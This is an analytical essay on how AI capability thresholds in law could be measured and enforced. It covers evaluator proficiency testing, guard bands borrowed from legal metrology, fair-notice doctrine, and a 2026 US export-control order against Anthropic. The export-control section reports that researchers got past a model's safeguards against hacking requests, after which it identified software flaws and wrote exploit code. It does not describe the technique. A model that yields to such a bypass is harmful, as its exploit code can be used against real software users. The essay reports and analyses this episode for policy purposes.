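Many proficiency tests use the laboratories' average as the accepted value. This makes sense when errors are equally likely in both directions, but it does not suit elicitation. In the reading exercise the average was 77.8. With an s of 2 points, the US institute would have scored 2.4 and the UK institute −2.3, so the organiser would have questioned both results, even though the US institute had drawn out more of the model's ability.

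An organiser could instead train a model to hide a skill of known strength and see which laboratories find it. The organiser could then check their results against a correct answer, but a deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to draw out than one that developed in ordinary training.

### Who checks the testers now

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the international network's first guidance for outside evaluators, completed that year. The guidance covers comparable settings and scoring, elicitation and the logs that testers should keep. In *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that evaluators at a European Commission workshop had peer-reviewed outside assessments of leading companies' models to help prepare rules on how to evaluate models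 under the AI Act.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is working on a system for scoring evaluators. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published its report in October, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would need expertise in the relevant danger, skill in testing, and independence from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The participants welcomed the proposal but raised concerns, and the AI Office says its views may change. These criteria address who is fit to test, and two evaluators who met them could still get different scores.

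Some testers now work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

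Embedded assessors can inspect settings and transcripts that an outsider would never see, and METR's presence in both companies could help it compare them. But if a company redacts details of the scaffold or the elicitation method, nobody else can repeat the test. A delay could also matter if a duty begins on release. The European AI Office has organised a workshop on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models.

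Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from January 2028. An auditor does not have to repeat any test to establish whether a company followed its own procedure, so two auditors could agree about a company even if no other laboratory could reproduce its score. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), notes that such audits need criteria for both the audit and the auditors.

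### Outside assessors for the classified test

Under Executive Order 14409, the Director of the NSA helps set the classified standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside this process has both the expertise and the role to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

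The centres already have secure facilities, relevant staff and government contracts, which would limit the extra time and cost. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess, but they do depend on the government. The NSA itself sponsors one of the centres the proposal names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Such a centre might readily report a technical fault but hesitate to challenge its sponsor's choice of threshold.

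The proposal could also provide a measure of reproducibility, which the current process lacks. If two centres tested the same models separately, officials would learn how much the classified score depends on the tester, without publishing the tasks or the threshold.

### Whether accreditation would come too early

Accreditation could lock in methods that are still poor. A laboratory that has spent months validating a procedure has a reason to keep using it. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, so a laboratory that began preparing for accreditation on that test in the spring might have finished after experts had abandoned it. Inspectors also find it easier to check that testers followed a written procedure than that they elicited a model's capabilities well. Testers might then stop trying new scaffolds, and their results would fall further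 behind what attackers could achieve. The cost of accreditation would be hardest on small non-profit evaluators.

ISO/IEC 17025 does not prescribe particular tests, so a laboratory can develop its own methods if it validates them. An accreditation body can also grant a "flexible scope", which lets the laboratory change its methods within a defined field without seeking approval each time. An AI scheme could accredit skills that stay useful when benchmarks change, such as keeping complete logs, checking a model's configuration against known scores, grading consistently and estimating uncertainty. Singapore's mathematics result shows why these routine skills matter, since the original fault alone lowered the model's score by more than six points.

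This reply is weaker for elicitation, because a laboratory has almost nothing to validate its method against. Regulators could begin with regular proficiency tests, publish the spread of results, and leave accreditation voluntary. Laboratories would then have a reason to find their errors, and could still change their methods as models improved.

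## How measurement law treats a reading near a limit

However well laboratories work, some scores will fall so close to a threshold that nobody can be sure which side the model is on. Traffic police and food inspectors have the same problem with their instruments. Their solutions come from legal metrology, the law and technical rules for measurements that have legal effect, such as a radar reading or the weight on a grocer's scale. These rules can settle in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt, though they cannot remove the doubt itself. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 includes such a rule for test scores.

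### Decision rules

A decision rule, set before anyone takes a measurement, states how uncertainty will count in comparing the reading with a limit. The main international guide on the subject is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), written by a joint committee of scientific and standards bodies and also published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body. It distinguishes the tolerance limit, the highest value the law permits, from the acceptance limit, the highest reading that passes. The interval between them is the guard band.

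Under the simplest rule, the two limits are the same, with no guard band. Metrologists call this simple acceptance, or "shared risk", because both sides bear the consequences of mistakes. It works well when the error is small, so regulators often cap the error too. In one procedure that OIML describes for checking measuring instruments, twice the standard uncertainty must not exceed a third of the error that the law allows the instrument. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, likewise holds in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) that simple acceptance criteria cannot on their own define a valid decision rule. By that standard, a law that imposes a duty "at 70% or above" is incomplete until it specifies how precise the test must be.

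Electrical testing laboratories keep their instruments, temperature, humidity and procedures within strict limits, and then treat the remaining error as negligible. They can do this because long experience with established methods has shown that the remaining error is small. An official test protocol for AI could also set strict conditions and treat the resulting score as final, which would give developers a clear answer, but nobody has shown that the remaining error is small for agent tests.

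When the rule is chosen also matters. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, points out that the same reading can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wider one. It therefore says the laboratory and its customer should agree on the rule before the measurement. If a Californian developer's model scores 52 on Monday and 48 on Tuesday, and the developer has not yet decided how to treat uncertainty, it can choose whichever rule suits it.

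### How likely a reading is to mislead

If the error follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), and little else is known about the item, the probability that its true value is within an upper limit is

P = Φ((L − y) / u)

Here L is the limit, y is the reading and u is the standard uncertainty. The function Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, measured in standard deviations from its centre. OIML calls P the conformance probability.

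For example, suppose a factory is allowed to discharge waste water with at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. An inspector gets a reading of 9.4, and u is 0.5. The reading is 1.2 standard uncertainties below the limit, and Φ(1.2) is 0.88, so there is an 88% chance that the water complies. If the reading is exactly 10, the chance is Φ(0), or 50%, so the inspector's decision is as likely to be wrong as right. A better instrument would make such close readings rarer, but a reading of exactly 10 would still leave the same chance of error.

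A guard band lowers the risk of one kind of mistake. ILAC gives the usual widths, and the table below applies them to an AI test with a threshold of 70% and a u of 1.5 points. In this version, a model is exempt from the duty only if its score is below the figure in the last column.

| Width of guard band | Greatest chance that a model which escapes should have been covered | Score needed to escape |
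|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Below 70% |
| 1.66u | 5% | Below 67.5% |
| 2u | 2.5% | Below 67% |
| 3u | 0.16% | Below 65.5% |
| 6u | Less than one in a million | Below 61% |

Each step down the table also brings in more models that are really below 70%. A guard band reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, so it always favours one side. OIML therefore treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

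### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

When an authority wants to punish someone, measurement uncertainty usually counts against the authority. OIML gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. There is a 97% chance that a driver measured at 104 km/h was over the limit, but that driver gets no ticket.

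British drink-driving law favours the driver without any calculation. The Road Traffic Act 1988 provides for two breath specimens and uses the lower result. If the two readings have independent errors and the same standard uncertainty, the lower one will on average be a little over half that uncertainty below the true value. If this rule applied to the Californian developer's two runs, the lower result, 48, would count, and the developer would not have to add safeguards.

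The margin can depend on the consequences of a reading over the limit. Nandrolone, a steroid banned as a growth promoter for livestock, also occurs naturally in some animals, so inspectors allow up to 2.00 micrograms per litre. In OIML's example, a laboratory adds a known amount of the drug to ten clean samples, measures them, and finds a standard deviation of 0.20. It treats a sample as suspect at 2.37 or above, which gives 95% confidence that the true value is over the limit. This is less confidence than a speeding ticket requires, but it is enough here because a suspect sample only leads to a second, confirmatory test.

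The laboratory multiplied its standard deviation by 1.83. The multiplier would have been 1.645 if the error were known precisely, but ten samples give only a rough estimate of it. With three samples, the multiplier would have been 2.92. Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed three runs for most of the tests in their EU score, so a margin based on those runs alone would have to be nearly twice as wide as one calculated with 1.645.

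Anti-doping laboratories use a formula that ILAC quotes from a 2014 document of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA):

decision limit = T + 1.645 × u_max

T is the threshold for the substance, and u_max is the largest standard uncertainty that WADA accepts. WADA usually derives u_max from proficiency tests. Every laboratory adds the same margin to T, however precise its own work is, so an athlete gains nothing from having a sample tested by a less precise laboratory.

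The position is reversed when a maker has to prove that a product is good enough to sell. OIML describes the default rule in ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking manufactured parts, which at the time moved the acceptance limit inwards by 2u. A part that passed had at most a 2.3% chance of being outside its specification. ILAC lists a narrower margin for the 2017 edition, with a risk of up to 5%. The 2u rule would also suit a safety limit. If a drinks can must withstand 490 kilopascals and u is 8.6, a can of that type would have to reach 507 in the test. The uncertainty counts against the maker, who may have to scrap or redesign some cans that were strong enough.

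Under a capability trigger, a developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards before release is like the maker of the can, while an authority seeking a fine for a missing safeguard is like the police officer with the radar. One guard band can hardly serve both purposes. The law could keep the threshold for the duty at 70% and require a higher reading before a penalty, as the speed limit remains 100 km/h for a driver who would get a ticket only at 107. The weakness is that developers who know the margin may treat the higher reading as the real threshold, as drivers tend to do.

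### The diesel cars

The largest European dispute over a margin of this kind concerned nitrogen oxides, which are polluting gases. The EU's Euro 6 standard limits new diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre. For years carmakers had to meet this limit only in a laboratory, and their cars emitted far more on the road. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) cites a study of 36 diesel vehicles over 234 trips, in which median emissions were about four times the limit. After the "Dieselgate" scandal, over software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, the Commission added an on-road test using portable measuring equipment in the car.

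Portable equipment is less accurate than laboratory equipment, and conditions vary from trip to trip, so in 2016 the Commission multiplied the limit by "conformity factors". The factor was 2.1 during a transitional period, which allowed a car to emit 168 milligrams per kilometre in the road test, and 1.5 afterwards, which allowed 120.

The Commission's reasoning appears in the 2018 judgment *Ville de Paris v Commission*. The factor of 1.5 was the sum of 1 for the limit itself and 0.5 for equipment error. The factor of 2.1 also allowed for differences between routes, since a car might perform quite differently on a summer afternoon in Estonia and a winter morning in Luxembourg. The Commission's research centre had used a model to estimate a range of 1.6 to 2.2, because there was not yet enough experience with road tests. The Commission argued that it had left the limit unchanged and only corrected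 for error. It planned to review the equipment margin every year, and a draft already reduced it from 0.5 to 0.43.

In metrological terms, this was a very wide guard band in the carmaker's favour. If the 0.5 was meant to cover 2u, then u was 20 milligrams per kilometre, and a car that truly emitted 110, well over the legal limit, would have passed the road test about 69% of the time.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid went to court because they wanted the power to keep such cars off their streets. On 13 December 2018, in case T-339/16 and two others, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the road-test limits. *Press Release No 198/18* (General Court of the European Union, 2018) gives its reasons. The Euro 6 limit was an essential element of the law, so only the Parliament and the Council could change it, and cars had to meet it in real driving. By multiplying the limit,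 the Commission had in effect changed it, which it had no power to do. The court added that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, a difference this large made it impossible to know whether a car met Euro 6. It kept the annulled limits in force for a time to avoid a legal gap.

The Commission then asked the Parliament and the Council to write the same factors into the law themselves, and to allow the Commission to revise them only downwards. It said that the court had not questioned the technical justification for the factors. That is a generous reading of the court's remark about the size of the difference. A parliamentary committee wanted the margin to cover only error in the measuring device. Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, lists the proposal as lapsed or withdrawn.

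Meanwhile Germany, Hungary and the Commission had appealed. On 13 January 2022, in case C-177/19 P and two others, the Court of Justice set the 2018 judgment aside because the cities had no right to bring the case, a reason unrelated to measurement. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022), a city can challenge an EU act directly only if it directly affects the city's legal position and leaves no discretion to those who carry it out. The vehicle approval rules stopped governments from blocking the sale of approved cars, but they did not stop a city from restricting local traffic. The cities were therefore not directly concerned, and the Court dismissed their actions as inadmissible. It did not decide whether the Commission had been entitled to set the factors.

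The 2018 judgment therefore has no legal force, though the Court of Justice did not reject its reasoning on the limits. That reasoning would be a smaller obstacle under the AI Act, because Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the Act's thresholds by delegated act. The emissions law gave the Commission no express power to change the limit for nitrogen oxides. A margin for test scores would be safer in a delegated act than in guidelines, which cannot change the law. The size of the margin would still matter, because two or three points on a threshold of 70% is easier to defend as a correction for error than a margin that raises the limit by half.

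The appeal also affects who can challenge a margin. Residents who fear that a margin is too generous may be unable to challenge it directly in the EU courts, as the cities found. A provider that faces new duties because a margin is too strict could probably show much more easily that it is directly concerned. The courts may therefore hear more from companies that want a wider margin than from people who want a narrower one.

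### A threshold of 70%

In the coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the average of ten runs on a 500-task test had an error (u) of about 0.5 points as a measure of performance on those tasks alone, and about 1.5 points as a measure of general coding ability. With the common margin of 2u on each side, the doubtful zone around a 70% threshold runs from 69% to 71% in the first case and from 67% to 73% in the second.

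| Measured score | Chance that the true value is at least 70%, if u is 0.5 | The same, if u is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | Almost none | 2% |
| 68% | Almost none | 9% |
| 69% | 2% | 25% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 71% | 98% | 75% |
| 72% | Almost certain | 91% |
| 73% | Almost certain | 98% |

ILAC describes how a laboratory can show the doubt in such results by using four outcomes instead of "pass" and "fail". With a u of 1.5, a score below 67% would be a pass, 67% to 70% a conditional pass, 70% to 73% a conditional fail, and anything higher a fail. The law would have to give the two conditional results some consequence, such as another test with new tasks, since repeating the same tasks would hardly help.

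If the law allows only two outcomes, it has to accept one kind of mistake near the threshold. Starting the duty at a reading of 73% would wrongly exempt a model whose true value is 72% about three times in four, while starting it at 67% would wrongly cover a model whose true value is 68% about as often.

Those odds apply only to models near the threshold, and there may be few of them. OIML notes that wrong decisions are less common when few items have values near the limit. If the true scores of new models were spread evenly between 40% and 90%, simple acceptance with a u of 1.5 would misclassify about one model in 42. The share would rise if developers aimed just below the threshold.

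A margin in the developer's favour has a further drawback if its width depends on the developer's own test, because a worse test then produces a wider margin. A single run of a 50-task test has a u of about 6.5 points when the tasks are treated as a sample of a wider ability. With a guard band of 2u, the duty would begin at 83%, instead of 73% with the large test, and the developer would have spent less on testing. With a margin in the public's favour, the duty would begin at 57% for the small test and 67% for the large one, so a developer with a model at 62% would have good reason to pay for the large test.

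WADA's formula avoids the problem by using one value of u for everyone. If u_max were set at 1.5 points, the duty would begin at 72.5% no matter who ran the test. The official test protocol would also need a minimum standard of precision, so that nobody could submit a single run of 50 tasks.

Regulators also have to avoid allowing for the same uncertainty twice. ILAC notes that the limits in many published standards already include a guard band, so laboratories need not add another. If the safety margin Koessler and colleagues propose already allows for errors in the test, a second margin at the testing stage would make the rule stricter than the regulator intended. The regulator should therefore state which errors the threshold already covers.

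### Margins that developers set themselves

Some developers have voluntarily given the public the benefit of the doubt. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it took the precaution of applying the stricter safeguards that its policy called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had not established that the model had reached the capability threshold for those safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had done for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

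These decisions follow the same logic as the drinks can example, since a model avoids the safeguards only if the evidence shows that it is below the threshold. But the safety margin has no fixed width. "We cannot rule it out" can cover doubts that no standard uncertainty includes, such as whether the testers found the best scaffold. Safeguards also come into effect when a model becomes too capable for its tests to show that it is below the threshold, which is sensible if the danger is serious.

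Such a margin is hard to enforce, like any threshold that a company leaves to its experts' judgement. Under SB 53, it binds a large developer only if the developer writes it into its framework. A cautious company therefore has some reason to publish only the threshold and keep the margin private.

### What does not carry over to AI

OIML limits its method to a single quantity, defined closely enough to have "an essentially unique true value". A can has one bursting strength, but a model such as Devstral-2 has a different pass rate in each scaffold. An official test protocol can produce a single value by fixing the scaffold, but the formula then gives only the probability that the model passes the threshold in that scaffold, not in a better one.

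Metrologists can also check their instruments against known quantities. A technician can test a scale with a standard kilogram, and the livestock laboratory knew how much nandrolone it had put into its samples, but nobody has a model with a known hacking ability of 70%. Testers can estimate u from the spread of their results, but that spread does not include an error that all the results share.

OIML assumes that testers have already corrected for every significant systematic error they recognise. In AI testing the most important such error, weak elicitation, usually lowers scores, and nobody knows by how much. If it typically lowers them by two points, a reading of 69% with a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points means a 75% chance that the model's true score is 70% or above, whereas the uncorrected formula gives 25%. This bias is a reason to put the guard band below the threshold in tests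 of dangerous abilities, but it does not help to decide how wide the band should be.

Finally, the method treats the limit as a fixed number. But Article 3(64) of the AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the limit is also a measurement with its own error. If each score has an independent u of 1.5 points, the difference between them has a u of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1 points, and the doubtful zone extends 4.2 points on each side instead of 3. Giving both models the same tasks would cancel some of that error, because an unusually easy or hard selection would affect both scores. A guard band cannot account for the later release of a stronger model, which would move the limit however precisely the testers had measured it.

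## What fair notice and due process require

A developer that owes a duty because its model scored just above a threshold might argue in court that it had no fair warning. This could mean that the law's wording is unclear, that it is clear but nobody could have predicted the test result, or that the authority kept its criteria secret. Courts treat these complaints very differently.

| Rule | Are the words unclear? | Is the result hard to predict? | Are the criteria secret? |
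|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(64) | Yes, "the most advanced" models | Yes | No |
| Californian framework with a numerical threshold | Only on points it leaves out, such as the number of runs | Near the threshold | No |
| Combined EU score proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues | No | Near the threshold, or more than six months ahead | No |
| US designation of covered frontier models | Yes, according to people at the briefings | Yes | Yes |

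### Unclear words

The usual starting point in American law is the Supreme Court's decision in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Richard Grayned had joined a demonstration beside an Illinois high school, and a court fined him $25 under a city ban on noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The Supreme Court explained that vague laws can trap people who had no warning, and leave police, judges and juries to make policy case by case. Where speech is at stake, they also lead people to avoid some lawful speech. The Court called the question close but upheld the ban, because Illinois courts had read similar words to cover only actual or imminent disruption, and anybody could judge a disturbance by its effect on normal school activity.

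Companies get less protection from vague laws. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld an ordinance that required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". It applied a looser test to business regulation with civil penalties, because companies can study the law before they act and ask the authority what it means. It added that a law can be less precise if it punishes only people who know what they are doing. The shop had displayed a drug magazine close to pipes and coloured rolling paper, so it had ample warning that the ordinance applied. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls the Court's categories blunt, but courts still use them to decide how clear a law must be.

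A US court would therefore probably uphold a loosely worded capability trigger if it applied to only a few large developers and carried civil penalties. A developer whose model led every public test could hardly claim not to know that the law might apply. If the penalties were criminal, the court would apply the stricter test.

A vague trigger would be easier to defend if the duty applied only to developers who know that their model has a dangerous ability. But developers could then avoid the duty by never testing for that ability, so such a rule needs a separate duty to test.

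The EU's Court of Justice is also less protective of businesses. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about fines for a cartel of pipe makers, it held that a rule can be foreseeable even if a company needs legal advice to understand it. The AI Act requires intent or negligence for a fine, which gives a provider some protection if it assessed its model carefully. But in *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court refused to excuse companies that had relied on their lawyers' mistaken reading of the law.

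A fair notice objection is stronger when an authority punishes a company under an interpretation the authority had not announced. The Environmental Protection Agency fined General Electric $25,000 for distilling a contaminated solvent before burning the waste. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the agency's reading of its own rules but cancelled the fine. It did so because a company reading the rules in good faith could not have identified the agency's interpretation with "ascertainable certainty", and the agency's own offices had disagreed about it.

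The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *FCC v. Fox* (2012). The broadcasting regulator had long tolerated isolated swear words, then adopted a stricter policy and applied it to programmes that Fox and ABC had already shown. The Court set aside the regulator's decisions, including fines of about $1.24 million against ABC stations, but did not decide whether the new policy was lawful for future broadcasts.

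Suppose a US agency enforced a law with the same wording as Article 3(64), and announced in 2028 that "the most advanced" models meant the top five on a named test. A developer that had ranked fourth since 2027 would have to comply after the announcement, but under these cases it would have a good defence against a fine for the months before it. Unclear wording is thus more likely to protect a developer from a penalty for past conduct than from the duty itself.

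An authority can clarify unclear wording by publishing guidance or naming a test. In the EU, the Court held in *Dansk Rørindustri* that the Commission cannot depart from its own published guidelines in an individual case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. This helps providers whose models are below the computation threshold, because the current guidelines do not require them to notify the Commission because of test scores alone.

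### Unpredictable results

In *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), a driver made the same complaint about California's alcohol limit, then 0.10%, arguing that it was too vague because people cannot tell by their senses when they have reached it. The state's supreme court disagreed, reasoning that the law gave an exact figure and that anyone who had drunk a substantial amount knew they might be over it. The US Supreme Court said more generally in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is vague if it is unclear what fact the government has to prove, but not merely because that fact is sometimes hard to establish.

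A noisy test with a published protocol and decision rule therefore differs from an undefined term. If a duty begins when a model averages 70% over ten runs of a dated test, everyone knows what the authority has to prove. Run-to-run variation only makes it harder to predict whether a particular model will reach 70%. If the duty instead depends on a phrase such as "high-impact capabilities", with no named test, the parties may disagree about what to measure.

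The comparison with drivers makes capability triggers look slightly fairer than they are, because a driver can stay sober, but a developer cannot compete at the frontier without building a capable model. However, if the authority makes the official test available, a developer can take it privately before releasing anything.

How much a private test helps depends on whether the authority would get the same result. Suppose the developer averages ten runs of a 500-task test and the authority later does the same. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each average has an error of 0.47 points, and the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

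√(0.47² + 0.47²) = 0.67 points

A developer that measured 68.9% would have a 5% risk of the authority measuring 70% or more. If laboratories also differed consistently from one another, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard deviation of the difference between the developer's and the authority's results would rise to 4.3 points. The developer would then have to measure about 63% to keep the risk at 5%. Disagreement between laboratories can thus reduce legal certainty far more than chance variation between runs. A law could avoid most of this effect by naming the laboratory whose result counts, or by letting a developer rely on its own properly conducted test.

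The wording of the trigger also affects what an authority must prove. In an American civil case, it usually has to show that its version of the facts is more likely than not to be true. If the duty depends on a model's true ability and the threshold is 70%, a reading of exactly 70% gives only an even chance that the model reached it, so the authority would narrowly fail. If the duty depends on the official reading, the authority has to prove only that it followed the protocol and got 70%. Defining the duty by the reading makes disputes simpler, but the law then treats a score as correct even when chance made it too high or too low.

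Clear drafting would not protect a duty from challenge if the test behind it were bad enough, because the developer could still object to the quality of the evidence. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and a court might well find it arbitrary to impose a heavy duty because the central estimate was just above 12 hours.

### Secret criteria

In *Heinrich* (C-345/06), the leading EU case on secret rules, the Court of Justice held in 2009 that legal certainty requires people to be able to find out exactly what their obligations are. Security staff at Vienna airport had made Gottfried Heinrich leave an aircraft in 2005 because he had tennis racquets in his cabin baggage. The list of banned articles was in an annex to an EU regulation, and the Commission had never published the annex. The Court held that the annex therefore had no binding force so far as it imposed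 obligations on individuals, but the rest of the regulation remained in force.

If the Commission fined a provider for exceeding a capability threshold it had kept secret, *Heinrich* would give the provider a very strong defence. The defence would be weaker if the Commission had shown the provider the threshold, because in the later dispute over cigarette tests the Court accepted that unpublished ISO standards could bind manufacturers who had access to them.

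Under the US Freedom of Information Act, an agency cannot hold a person to a general rule that it should have published in the Federal Register but did not, unless that person had "actual and timely notice" of it. The Act exempts properly classified material from this requirement, so a developer facing a penalty under a classified threshold might have to rely on the constitutional right to fair notice. The text of the Due Process Clause has no such exemption, but courts have room to weigh national security when they apply it.

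The timing of the duty can remove much of the problem. If the duty begins only when an official tells a particular developer that its model is covered, the developer cannot break the rule before learning that it applies. Designation by the EU Commission works this way. Secrecy still prevents the developer from planning ahead or checking that officials treat its competitors the same way, so arbitrary decisions remain a concern.

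Courts are more willing to accept secret evidence than secret rules. In *Al Haramain* (2012), a US appeals court let the Treasury use classified information against a charity the Treasury had linked to terrorism. But the court held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with security clearance see the material. In *Kadi* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice likewise required at least a summary of the reasons where security prevented full disclosure. By analogy, an authority could keep its hacking tasks secret while giving the developer its score, the kinds of ability tested and an explanation of the decision.

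### The June 2026 export-control order

All three complaints arose within a few days in a dispute in the United States. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

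At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

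Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

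Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Lutnick gave no facts to support that view and did not mention a test, a score or a threshold.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, but restricted foreign nationals from every country. It also questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives answers but not the model's weights, and the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that a foreign competitor can still copy some of a model's abilities through distillation.

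### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was and what had happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown officials how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official also told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

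Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor and already known. The company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that all eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration.

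The two sides met almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models. Lutnick did not publish a standard for future cases. In his letter of 26 June he reserved the right to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

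Rozenshtein accepts that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but mainly criticizes the government for acting through a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, and the Defense Secretary, who was already in a public fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Without a stated standard, an outsider could not tell whether officials were responding to a danger or punishing a critic. The Supreme Court warned about this kind of arbitrary enforcement in *Grayned*. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

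Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risk and that an "is informed" letter does not need the agreement of other departments. When a member asked about writing rules in advance, he replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The government can also point out that the new filter appeared within 18 days, which shows that the pressure worked but not that the danger justified it.

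On 18 June, four Members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what criteria and evidence the department had used, whether it had judged all models by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had seen the facts and had a chance to fix the problem before the order. Other developers would need answers to the same questions to predict whether they might face a similar order.

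### What process Anthropic was due

US courts decide how much procedure the government owes with the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. The balance favoured the government in *Mathews*, where the Supreme Court let officials stop a man's disability benefits before a hearing, partly because they had asked him for written evidence and he could have a full hearing later.

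Another Anthropic dispute shows how the test applies to a national security decision about AI. In early 2026 the government designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Officials relied on a four-page memorandum in which they claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation, but Anthropic cannot access the models once the military has installed them.

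In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the designation violated due process. The company could easily have corrected the mistake if officials had told it what they believed. Unless the government shows a specific need for urgency, it must notify the company, disclose the unclassified material it plans to use, and allow at least a written reply before it decides. The judge took this rule from appeals court decisions on terrorist organisations and from one issued nine days before the ruling, on a firm that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company".

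The June order is a harder case. Officials believed people could already misuse a publicly released model, which is a better argument for urgency than a theoretical fault in a future military product. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic also had some warning and a chance to act. The government could argue that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, as the Supreme Court held in 1933, but the order also restricted people inside the United States.

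The risk of a mistake weighs in Anthropic's favour. The central question was whether Fable gave attackers anything that weaker models did not, and both sides could have tested that with the same prompts. Urgency can justify acting before a hearing, but it is much harder to see how it justifies sending a company an order without giving it the facts behind the order. A short suspension, with written reasons at once and a hearing within days, would have protected the public just as well.

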